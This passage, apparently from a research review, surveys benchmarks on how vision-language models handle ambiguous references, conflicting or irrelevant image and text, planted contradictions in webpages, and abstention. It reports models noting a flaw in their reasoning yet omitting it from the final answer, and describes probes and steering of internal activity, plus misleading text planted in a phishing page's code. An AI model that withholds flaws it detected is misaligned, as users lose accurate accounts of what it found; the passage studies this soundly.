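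About half of the explicit human replies were questions, whereas the models only described several candidates and never asked. Describing the candidates is sometimes better than asking. If there are three buses, listing their colours answers the question in one sentence and saves the user a turn. Asking is better when there are many candidates or when each answer would be long. An implicit reply can also be good enough for a user who can see the photo, because they will notice if the model has picked the wrong bus, but a blind user may not know there is another bus.

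When a model described only one candidate, it chose the largest or the most central about 77% of the time, compared with 45% to 52% for a random choice. Testoni and colleagues treat this as a bias to warn users about. Choosing that candidate is also a reasonable guess about what the photographer meant, though much less so if the photographer couldn't see the scene.

Step-by-step reasoning made the final answers worse. GPT-4o mentioned several candidates in its reasoning in 69% of cases, but none of the three models tested this way acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. An application that displayed only the last line of the reply would hide the other candidates from the user.

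The word used to pick someone out can also mislead a model. The team generated images of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo, an open model, described both people almost every time. The researchers then added an adjective linked to a stereotype, as in "What is the assertive person wearing?" Nothing in the images showed which person the adjective described, so the reference was unclear and the information needed to resolve it was missing. The models now usually described only one person, and in most categories they more often chose the one who fitted the stereotype.

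These models date from 2024, and the more recent evidence comes mostly from small models. In *AQuA* (2026), which grades questions by how ambiguous they are, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 98% on the unambiguous questions and between 0% and 2% on questions at the three levels of ambiguity. The untrained baseline in *Clarify or Answer* (2026) also answered the vast majority of ambiguous questions directly, and usually wrongly. When it occasionally did ask something, it only rephrased the user's question.

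Chatbots often end a reply by offering to do something else, so the judge in *AmbiSteer* (2026) does not count such offers as clarifying questions. It also gives no credit if the reply settles on one candidate before asking. For example, "The bus is red. Did you mean a different one?" would not count, although it is more useful than "The bus is red" alone.

### When the scene settles it

People leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in. Testoni and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is at a busy junction with Anne and asks her where "the bus" is headed. If Anne knows that he likes vintage buses and sees one in the distance, she doesn't need to ask which bus he means. Their test excludes photos with an obvious candidate, so it can't show whether a model would ask for clarification unnecessarily.

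*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studies remarks whose meaning depends on the scene. In one example, a speaker looks at people around a dimly lit dining table and asks one of them, "did someone forget to pay the electricity bill?" The speaker wants that person to adjust the lamp. The model chooses among four interpretations. One wrong answer takes the remark literally (check for billing errors), another involves something not in the scene (open the curtains), and the third suits a different scene.

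The benchmark has 1,677 remarks, each with its own image. On a sample of 400, people chose the right meaning 94% of the time. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72.3%, and GPT-4o scored 62.3%. More than half of Qwen's mistakes were literal readings. On the part of the benchmark drawn from film scenes, adding the images to the words raised Qwen's score from 29.6% to 74.2% and GPT-4o's from 46.4% to 65.1%. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 69.5%, when it worked from its own short caption instead of the image, perhaps because the caption left out distracting details.

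Nam and colleagues used multiple choice because someone who hears a remark about darkness could reasonably turn on a light or open a curtain. This makes grading easier but prevents models from asking what the speaker wants. The results show how often models misunderstand a hint, but not whether they would ask unnecessary questions about hints they understood.

As with corrections, a model should ask a question when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the nuisance of asking. For the lamp, the best guess is probably right and a mistake would do little harm, so the listener should adjust it without asking. If someone photographs two medicine bottles and asks, "How many of these should I take?", even a 95% chance of choosing the right bottle is too low to justify guessing. Giving the dose for each bottle by name might avoid both the risk and the extra question.

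RACQUET has no controls to test this judgement. *Clarify or Answer* has a contrast set of unambiguous questions, which would expose a model that always asked. Harder controls would be questions like Bob's, where the wording fits several things but the scene or the conversation makes clear which one he means.

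## What do models do with contradictory or irrelevant material?

A shop's webpage may give two brand names for one product, or a caption may not fit its photo. In a test from early 2025, the best of six models found about half of such contradictions, although the prompt stated that there was one. When an image and a text disagree, some models usually follow the text and others the image, and the same model can do either depending on the task. Irrelevant material typically lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, much less than a plausible false statement does.

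### Contradictions planted in webpages, slides and posters

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, built a set of 534 pages, each with one planted error. The same group later reused some of the screenshots in RUMS. They planted the errors in four steps:

1. They collected 349 webpages and 172 presentations, and software listed the text fields and pictures on each one.
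2. o1 proposed edits that would create a contradiction and named the element or pair of elements at fault. It also checked its own proposals and could revise a rejected one once. This produced 2,534 proposals, of which 2,446 passed.
3. Software dropped the edits it could not carry out, leaving 1,273, and made changes directly in the page or slide file, so the results had none of the black rectangles found in some other tests.
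4. People reviewed 747 edited pages and kept 534.

The examples below come mostly from the instructions to o1.

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 138 | A tea is "Caffeinated" in its title and "Caffeine-free" in its description |
| Identity misattribution | 84 | A product page names both IKEA and Lorell as the brand |
| Contextual mismatch | 141 | A cheerful photo of diplomats illustrates an article about violent clashes |
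| Quantitative discrepancy | 76 | A graph labelled "50% growth" has flat bars |
| Impossible time or place | 95 | A map labelled "North America" shows European landmarks |

Some examples are weak. Another misattribution example is a product made in China by an American company, which is ordinary. The reviewers may have removed items like that.

In the main test, models had to describe the error in their own words. In an easier version, they chose from a list that described every element on the page.

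| Model | Webpages | Slides, charts and diagrams | Posters | All | All, choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47.9% | 59.2% | 38.7% | 51.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 42.6% | 31.0% | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.5% | 29.1% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 22.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2% | 22.0% | 7.0% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% | 24.2% | 4.9% | 14.2% | 15.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.9% | 24.4% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 4.3% |

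The questions in the MMIR dataset begin by telling the model that the page contains an error, so these are rates of guided detection. The dataset has no control items. o1's lead is also hard to interpret because o1 invented the errors and judged which ones were visible.

All the models struggled with quantitative discrepancies. o1 and GPT-4o were furthest ahead of the open models on factual contradictions and misattributed identities. Accuracy also fell as pages became more crowded. Webpages had 39 elements on average, posters 28, and slides, charts and diagrams 9. Crowding doesn't fully explain the drop, because o1 did worse on posters than on webpages.

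The evidence is less clear on where errors are easiest to find. In the preprint, models did best when two elements of the same kind conflicted, especially two pictures, and worst when a single element was out of place. In the published version, which covers eight models, Yan and colleagues report that models did well on errors within one medium, particularly text, and struggled when a picture and a text conflicted. Both versions suggest that comparing a picture with a text is harder than comparing two elements of the same kind.

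The list of descriptions gave GPT-4o its largest gain, almost 15 points. Because the list turned the pictures into text and split the page into parts, the gain suggests that much of GPT-4o's difficulty lay in reading the page. Prompting helped less. Asking the open models to reason step by step changed their scores by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. Drawing numbered boxes around the elements raised GPT-4o's score by 5.3 points but did little for the other models.

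Yan and colleagues also had models name five suspect parts of the page, drew boxes around those parts, and asked again. Scores rose by 4.4 points for GPT-4o, 4.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and almost nothing for o1. They call this the best of the prompting methods, but GPT-4o did slightly better with boxes around everything. The method also relied on the page's underlying file to place the boxes, and a user with only a screenshot wouldn't have that file.

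### Which source wins when image and text disagree?

MMIR asks models to find a conflict, while other tests ask an ordinary question and check which of the conflicting sources the answer follows. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 5,500 questions about everyday photos, documents, illustrated maths problems and webpages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one sentence supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one. For example, when a pizza had green pepper on it, the false sentence said it had broccoli. A third version of each question came with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia instead. The prompt warned that the text might contain mistakes.

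The researchers first recorded each model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone. Where these differed, they checked which one the model gave when it had both. With $p_{\text{txt}}$ and $p_{\text{img}}$ for the shares of answers that matched the text and the image, the text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}.$$

The table gives accuracy in the first three columns of figures and the text preference ratio in the last two.

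| Task and model | Image only | With true text | With false text | TPR, true text | TPR, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 50% | 10% |
| Photos: GPT-4o | 78.4% | 89.3% | 70.8% | 69% | 27% |
| Photos: Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 13% | 29% |
| Photos: LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 86% | 86% |
| Maths: Claude Sonnet | 56.3% | 68.1% | 49.3% | 58% | 29% |
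| Maths: GPT-4o | 58.9% | 73.7% | 41.2% | 85% | 49% |
| Maths: Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.4% | 77.8% | 28.9% | 85% | 70% |
| Maths: LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.8% | 74.8% | 19.7% | 89% | 84% |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which followed false sentences about photos as often as true ones, but not Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o, which followed true sentences far more often than false ones and so must have been checking them against the image.

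The ratio can also mislead, because it leaves out every answer that matches neither of the earlier answers word for word. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was only 29% with false text about photos, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. The model apparently gave many answers that the ratio leaves out.

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) reaches a different conclusion using a simpler task. The task paired a photo with a caption naming something else, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Four small open models were asked either what was in the image or what the caption said, so each question had one right answer. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, because they tended to report what was in the image.

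Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not consistently favor the image or the caption. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photos, it was right about the image 91.7% of the time and about the caption 86.0%. On CIFAR-10, it was right about the caption 98.3% of the time but about the image only 34.5%. CIFAR-10 photos are only 32 pixels square, so they provided little visual evidence against a clear caption.

The researchers then altered the model's internals to see what decided the outcome. They multiplied the output of one attention head (a small component that moves information between parts of the input) by ten. This made the model more likely to report whichever source the question asked about. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images to 44.5% and hardly affected the captions. The images themselves were no clearer, so part of the failure lay in selecting the right source.

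In ISEval, the false statement is in the maths problem itself. The table shows how often seven of the models followed each source in the problems that Yang and colleagues class as image-text conflicts and in the rest.

| Model | Conflicts: image | Conflicts: text | Other problems: image | Other problems: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 36% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 39% | 38% | 61% |
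| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 36% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49% | 47% | 32% | 64% |
| Grok 3 | 41% | 56% | 28% | 71% |
| aya-vision-32b | 31% | 66% | 22% | 77% |
| aya-vision-8b | 27% | 70% | 15% | 83% |

All ten models in the study followed the image more often in the conflict problems than in the others. These scores are less reliable than they look, because some of the "conflicts" aren't real and the published prompt for the judge model includes the false statement and the tested model's answer but not the image.

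### Do the studies really disagree?

Yang and colleagues present their results as a correction to *Words or Vision*, but the two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Both tested GPT-4o on maths problems from MathVista, although not all of ISEval's problems come from there. Leaving out the replies that followed neither source, GPT-4o followed the text in ISEval's conflicts in

$$\frac{44.0}{44.0 + 54.8} \approx 45\%$$

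of cases. With false text in *Words or Vision*, the figure was 49%. On documents, the same model followed false text only 18% of the time. Changing the task made much more difference than changing the study.

Models also differ in how often they follow false text. On documents, Claude Sonnet did so 3% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT-7B 88%. Yang and colleagues suggest that size and better training explain such gaps, but size made little difference in their own results. aya-vision-32b followed the image only four percentage points more often than the 8b version, and the two Qwen models differed by two points. Size mattered more in *Words or Vision*, where the largest LLaVA-NeXT model followed false text about photos 68% of the time and the smallest 86%.

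The disagreement with Hua and colleagues is harder to settle because their study and *Words or Vision* have no models in common. LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured text in one study and LLaVA-OneVision favoured images in the other, but the questions also differed. Running both models on both tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the questions.

Deng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for favouring text, which is that developers train these models on far more text than images. If $N$ training examples are text only and $M$ include images, their upper limits on the model's expected error contain the terms

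$$\text{text: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{images and text: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ measures how far a model's errors on the two kinds of data can differ. With nine text examples for every one with an image, the weights are 10% and 90%. This allows for larger errors on inputs with images, but an upper limit on error doesn't determine which source a model will follow. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision are also built on language models trained mainly on text, and they favoured the image.

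*Which Source Wins?* (August 2026) supports the view that the task matters. It gave models conflicting images and texts, then degraded each source in turn. On arithmetic problems, degrading the text changed the preferences of five of six models more than degrading the image did. On charts, degrading the image had the larger effect on all six. GPT-5.6-Luna showed the same reversal, and Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the other models on charts.

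Recent models still struggle with contradictory material. *C³PO* (2026), a test that combines video, audio, images and text, found that people did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini generated the test items, so the gap might be even larger on items generated by another model. The performance of smaller open models often dropped sharply when the sources contradicted each other.

### When is it reasonable to follow the text?

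Text can contain facts that a photo cannot show. If a shirt looks yellow under a lamp but the seller describes it as white, most buyers would believe the seller. A model that also relied on the description would count as biased in some of these tests.

A simple calculation shows when following the text pays. Suppose a model reads the image correctly with probability $a$, the text is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. When the two give different answers, the text is the better bet if

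$$q(1-a) > a(1-q), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > a.$$

LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered only 36% of the maths problems correctly from the image alone, so if half the added sentences are true, it should follow them. Doing so raised its accuracy to an average of 47% across the true and false sentences. On photos, it was right 79% of the time without added text, and following the text lowered its average to 61%. Its mistake was relying on the text about as much for photos as for maths problems.

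Other models seem to adjust at least partly. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the text when their answer from the text was confident and their answer from the image was uncertain, and to follow the image when the opposite was true. When both answers were uncertain, the models often gave a third answer. This pattern is sensible if the models' confidence is well founded.

Following the text is harder to defend when the question specifies the other source, as in the caption experiment, or when the writer may want to deceive. One test in *Words or Vision* asked models to identify the brand that a phishing page was imitating. The researchers gave them a screenshot and the text from the page's code, after adding an invented brand to that text. Molmo-7B's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. Both the question and the warning made clear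 that the screenshot was the better evidence, so Molmo's reliance on the text was not reasonable.

### Misleading text inside the image

Sometimes the text is part of the picture, for example on a sign or label. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests how misleading text in photos affects models' judgements of where the photos were taken. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified only 35% of the altered photos as containing a conflict, and GPT-4o mini 14%. When asked to name the country, Gemini followed the misleading text in 38% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 57%. Gemini's rate of following the text ranged from 24% to 63% depending on where the photos came from.

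Signs are usually among the best clues to a location, so a model that ignored them would do worse on ordinary photos. Good fakes fool people too. The low detection rates are more worrying, because the question about conflicts had directed the models' attention to the text. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and the paper calls for tests on more models.

### Irrelevant pictures and text

Irrelevant material leaves the right answer unchanged, so any consistent drop in accuracy comes from distraction. Liu, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant images and text to school science questions in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI conference, 2026). An image generator produced landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, and GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with averages over the 15 models that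 have results for both versions.

| Distraction | Average | Largest loss | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture added to a question without one | −1.5 | −5.9 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Picture added beside the original | −0.3 | −4.6 | −2.1 | +1.0 |
| Text added to a question without a hint | −5.1 | −9.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Text inserted into an existing hint | −2.5 | −8.3 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally distracts models more than pictures do. But the comparison is uneven, because the pictures were merely irrelevant while some of the text was false, such as "The Earth is actually flat." In a breakdown by hint type for one model, VL-Rethinker, contradictory and misleading hints lowered accuracy by about 3 points, irrelevant ones lowered it by 1.3, and non sequiturs had no effect. These losses are smaller than in the main results for the same model, so the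 order of the hint types is more informative than the exact figures. That order suggests that falsehood does more harm than the use of text as such.

*Words or Vision* reports similar results. An unrelated Wikipedia passage lowered accuracy on photos by at most 3.3 points across the ten models, while a false sentence lowered it by more than 25 points for most of them. Unrelated passages reduced accuracy more on other tasks. GPT-4o lost 6 points on maths problems, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy at identifying brands fell from 79% to 16% when the passage replaced the text from the web page's code. Models also based more answers on the text when the passage shared words with the question than when it was unrelated, which matters for systems that search for background material before answering.

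The ranking of text and pictures changed when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with questions about real-world scenes.

| Model | No distraction | Extra text | Extra picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.2% | 62.1% | 57.0% |
| LLaVA | 56.5% | 54.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | About 58% | About 58% |

Distracting pictures harmed two of the three models more than distracting text did. Many science questions give most of the necessary information in words, but a question about a street scene depends on the photo, and a second picture distracts from it. Whether pictures or text distract more may therefore depend on which one contains the answer.

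A few of the science results look like artefacts. Adding an unrelated picture beside the original raised the scores of three models by more than 6 points, though it is unlikely to have made the questions easier. Without those three, the average change was −2.0 instead of −0.3. The scores of both Qwen2-VL models did not change at all when a picture was added to questions without one, or when a picture was added on top of distracting text. Liu and colleagues take the second result to mean that the models ignored the picture or were already failing because of the text, but the picture may also never have reached the models.

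Some of the apparent robustness may come from familiarity, since the training data for InternVL2 and LLaVA included the original science questions. An earlier preprint, *On the Robustness of Multimodal Language Model Towards Distractions*, also reports that text distracts more. It has the same lead authors and appears to be a first version of this study, so it is not independent confirmation.

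## Do models notice flaws that they do not mention?

Some models notice flaws that they do not mention, at least occasionally. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that a lipstick's title and packaging showed different brands, then gave one brand as its answer without mentioning the conflict. Yan and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a flaw but leave it out of their answer to comply with the user. Pramono and colleagues make a similar claim about videos with missing evidence.

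Models' answers to direct questions, their written reasoning and their internal activity all show that they can detect more flaws than they report. This is much weaker evidence that a model had already detected a particular flaw when it failed to mention it.

### Asking about the flaw

Yan and colleagues first gave each model only the image and the request from RUMS, their set of flawed requests, and used a model judge to determine whether the reply pointed out the flaw. Its judgments closely matched people's on a sample of o3's replies (Matthews coefficient 0.94). The researchers then asked a yes/no question about the flaw, such as whether the page contained a contradiction. The table shows the percentage of flaws each model pointed out without the question, then the percentage of yes/no questions it answered correctly.

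| Model | Missing object | Ambiguous reference | Contradiction | Impossible task | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28 / 96 | 38 / 98 | 25 / 75 | 42 / 78 | 31.5 / 83.5 |
| o4-mini | 21 / 98 | 29 / 99 | 51 / 85 | 22 / 91 | 34.7 / 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 90 | 37 / 95 | 32 / 29 | 32 / 90 | 35.4 / 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63 / 96 | 45 / 70 | 35 / 29 | 27 / 87 | 40.4 / 62.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 / 89 | 29 / 96 | 40 / 42 | 25 / 62 | 33.8 / 63.8 |
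| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 / 96 | 43 / 18 | 19 / 3 | 11 / 76 | 22.5 / 43.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8 / 92 | 10 / 74 | 10 / 3 | 2 / 67 | 7.5 / 46.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 17 / 50 | 15 / 83 | 17 / 45 | 18 / 87 | 16.7 / 61.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8 / 31 | 29 / 77 | 8 / 39 | 5 / 26 | 10.2 / 38.8 |

The high scores on the yes/no questions are hard to interpret because the right answer is the same for every question in a category. It is "no" for missing objects (is the object present?) and impossible tasks (can the task be done?), and "yes" for the other two categories, as the contradictions at the start of the published dataset confirm. The category sizes imply 300 correct answers of "no" and 354 of "yes", but the paper reverses these counts.

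A model that always answered "no" would score 46% overall, more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and almost the same as InternVL2.5-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for 96% of the missing objects but only 3% of the contradictions. A strong tendency to answer "no" would produce both results.

o3 and o4-mini did well in all four categories, so they were not just repeating one answer. But the questions may have hinted at the right answer. Asking whether a task can be done, for instance, suggests that there may be an obstacle. Without sound requests for comparison, we can't tell how often these models would have reported flaws that weren't there.

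Contradictions, the largest category, do not fit well with the claim that models notice flaws they do not mention. GPT-4o pointed out 32% of them unprompted but confirmed only 29% when asked whether one existed. Three other models also did worse when asked. Perhaps having to answer in one word kept the models from comparing different parts of the page. For flaws outside this category, GPT-4o's rate rose from 38% unprompted to 91% when asked.

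Naming the flaw in a question also makes it easier to find, so a model that finds it when asked may not have noticed it before. Similarly, an editor who misses a repeated word will usually find it after someone says that the sentence contains one.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) made a similar comparison with control items. Their benchmark, VAD-R, contains questions about unedited photos, and half of the questions are unanswerable. Models first answered the questions normally and then judged whether each one could be answered.

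| Models | Task | Unanswerable questions rejected | Answerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Answer normally | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Eight open models | Judge answerability | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | Answer normally | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models | Judge answerability | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The difference between the two rejection rates grew from 11 to 55 points for the open models and from 14 to 63 for the closed models. The question therefore did more than encourage models to say "no", though the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the sound questions. As with MM-AQA, the improvement may be somewhat inflated, because a model had checked the unanswerable questions in advance and kept only 926 of 4,066.

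### When the reasoning mentions the flaw

Yan and colleagues also told models to reason step by step in one marked section and give their final answer in another. The judge scored the two sections separately. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but in 17.7% of its answers. The gap was between 14 and 18 percentage points for o3, o4-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Maverick.

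The four small open models had no such gap between their reasoning and their answers, because their reasoning mentioned the flaw in less than 10% of cases.

The size of the gap depends partly on the format. In an ordinary reply, a model can mention a problem while explaining its answer, and the user will see it. Here the instructions moved the explanation into a separate section. Yan and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-4o and o3 appears below, beside the results for ordinary replies.

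| Flaw | GPT-4o: ordinary reply | GPT-4o: reasoning | GPT-4o: answer | o3: ordinary reply | o3: reasoning | o3: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 44.4% | 39.0% | 34.0% | 28.2% | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| Ambiguous reference | 37.0% | 21.0% | 8.6% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| Contradiction | 32.4% | 44.5% | 7.0% | 25.4% | 40.8% | 5.9% |
| Impossible task | 31.6% | 46.8% | 26.6% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
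| All | 35.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 31.5% | 28.0% | 13.5% |

GPT-4o mentioned only about five percentage points more of the flaws in its reasoning than in its ordinary replies, and o3 mentioned fewer in its reasoning. Users would therefore have seen most of what the reasoning revealed in an ordinary reply.

Contradictions are the main exception. They account for all of o3's gap and about two-thirds of GPT-4o's, and both models mentioned more of them in their reasoning than in ordinary replies. But a short answer can be reasonable even if it leaves the contradiction out. In the lipstick example, the title named MAC but the tubes were labelled Petansy. Both models weighed the evidence and answered "Petansy", which is probably right. They had not simply accepted the title, but the omission still matters because a shopper would want to know that the listing was misleading.

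Another published example is even weaker. GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned several laptops, and its answer was to shut down and store each of them. Yan and colleagues present this as a failure to act on the ambiguity, but they instruct the judge to accept a reply that covers every candidate.

### Telling models that they may abstain

TRAPSBench provides stronger evidence because each flawed item has a matching control. Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models on its hidden outcomes, shortened videos and unanswerable questions. They used a plain prompt that did not mention abstention and a second prompt that added an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often ten of the models abstained under each prompt, along with their scores on PECS, which combines accuracy on the controls with selective abstention.

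| Model | Flawed items: plain → instructed | Controls: plain → instructed | PECS: plain → instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 12% → 66% | 0.2% → 1.8% | 0.071 → 0.402 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.018 → 0.224 |
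| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 29% → 74% | 1.4% → 5.5% | 0.180 → 0.446 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% | 0.079 → 0.101 |

The instruction made the large models much more selective. On the shortened videos alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate rose from 17% to 92%, while its false abstentions on the controls rose only from 0.2% to 2.6%. Its accuracy on the controls hardly changed, so in most of its failures under the plain prompt, it was able to recognise that the outcome was missing. The three small models at the bottom of the table gained much less.

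However, the plain prompt was not neutral. It told the model that it was part of a robotic system, that its output would directly inform control decisions, and that it should finish with an answer. A person given those instructions might also guess. The second prompt allowed the model to abstain and also gave it a reason to check the evidence, so the comparison does not show whether the model had already noticed the problem under the plain prompt.

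Reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the flawed items with reasoning and 34% without it. Under the plain prompt, however, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B abstained on 29%, compared with 38% for the Instruct version. With the instruction, the Thinking version abstained more often. These two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Changing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget made almost no difference.

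Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 failures from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of the replies described something that was not in the video. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exact times for an object hitting a wall and bouncing back, though the motion was completely hidden. The three models with reasoning traces expressed doubt in those traces in only 17% to 24% of the failures. Models therefore do sometimes suppress doubt, but most of these failures showed no written sign of it.

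### Reading a model's internal activity

A model might detect a flaw without mentioning it. To look for signs of this, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce. For an input with activations $h$, the probe computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that flawed inputs tend to score higher than sound ones.

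AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed input scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{flawed}} > s_{\text{sound}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{sound}}).$$

A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The best score for Qwen3-VL 8B on TRAPSBench was 0.91, so the probe would rank 91% of such pairs correctly.

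Pramono and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on another, because probes tested on the same kind of data had reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer. Such a probe could just be detecting the wall. The transfer test is better, but the figure of 0.91 is the highest of 12 transfer results, each taken from the best of 37 layers. The 12 results ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and averaged 0.79.

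Some of the transfers may also have been too easy. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, a probe trained on shortened videos scored 1.000 on questions with false premises. Both datasets use the same control videos, so the probe may have identified the controls because it was trained on them.

The most useful test included only the flawed items that a model had answered instead of abstaining, along with their paired controls. The AUROC stayed well above chance for most transfers, with medians of 0.73 to 0.82 across the three models. So the models' internal activity usually distinguished flawed from sound inputs even when the model did not abstain.

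That still does not mean the model had inferred that the question was unanswerable. A model's activity encodes many details of its input, including some that may never affect the reply. If the activity that represents a large wall differs between the flawed videos and the controls, a probe can use that difference even if the model has not inferred what the wall hides.

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, checked how much of such a signal came from the question alone. They asked about film clips and created false premises by changing one detail in the question, such as the colour of a shirt. Probes detected the false visual premises with 77% to 86% accuracy in seven of eight open models. Probes on the eighth scored almost 100%, and the team left that model out of some averages. A classifier using only the words of the question reached 73%. After the team removed the features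 that predicted the label from the text, the probes still scored three to seven points higher than the text-only classifier.

VAD-R provides better evidence because He and Chen removed questions whose wording revealed the label. They calculated the average difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activity between answerable and unanswerable questions while the model was judging answerability. The same difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model was about to answer normally, compared with 0.92 during the judging task. At least in this small model, most of the information was present even when the model was not asked about answerability.

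A model's output probabilities can also reflect a flaw that its reply doesn't mention. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to objecting on every flawed item and 5% on every sound one. If it always chooses its most likely reply, it will never object, even though those probabilities perfectly separate flawed items from sound ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found something similar in text models. The difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid and invalid items at 0.887 without any probe. The paper concludes that "the knowledge is not hidden" and that the verdict is lost at the last step.

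Some internal measures are uninformative. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) measured how sensitive the older model InstructBLIP was to the removal of visual evidence. This sensitivity was near chance at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, because a model can rely heavily on an image that does not contain the answer.

### Changing the activity

To find out whether a signal affects the reply, researchers can alter it while the model is running, which is called steering. Pramono and colleagues subtracted the average activity on controls from the average activity on flawed items and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $v$, which they added to the activity $h$ in one layer:

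$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should push a model towards abstaining and a negative one towards answering. The team used positive values on controls and negative ones on flawed items. The table shows abstention rates before and after the strongest change.

| Model | Prompt | Controls, direction added | Flawed items, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Plain | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
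| Qwen3-VL 8B | Instructed | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Plain | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Instructed | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Plain | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Instructed | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

The direction clearly affected abstention, as *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also found for text models. But an increase in abstention on the controls means the model refused questions it could have answered. A more relevant test would be to add the direction to flawed items that the model had answered under the plain prompt and check whether it then abstained on them while still answering the controls.

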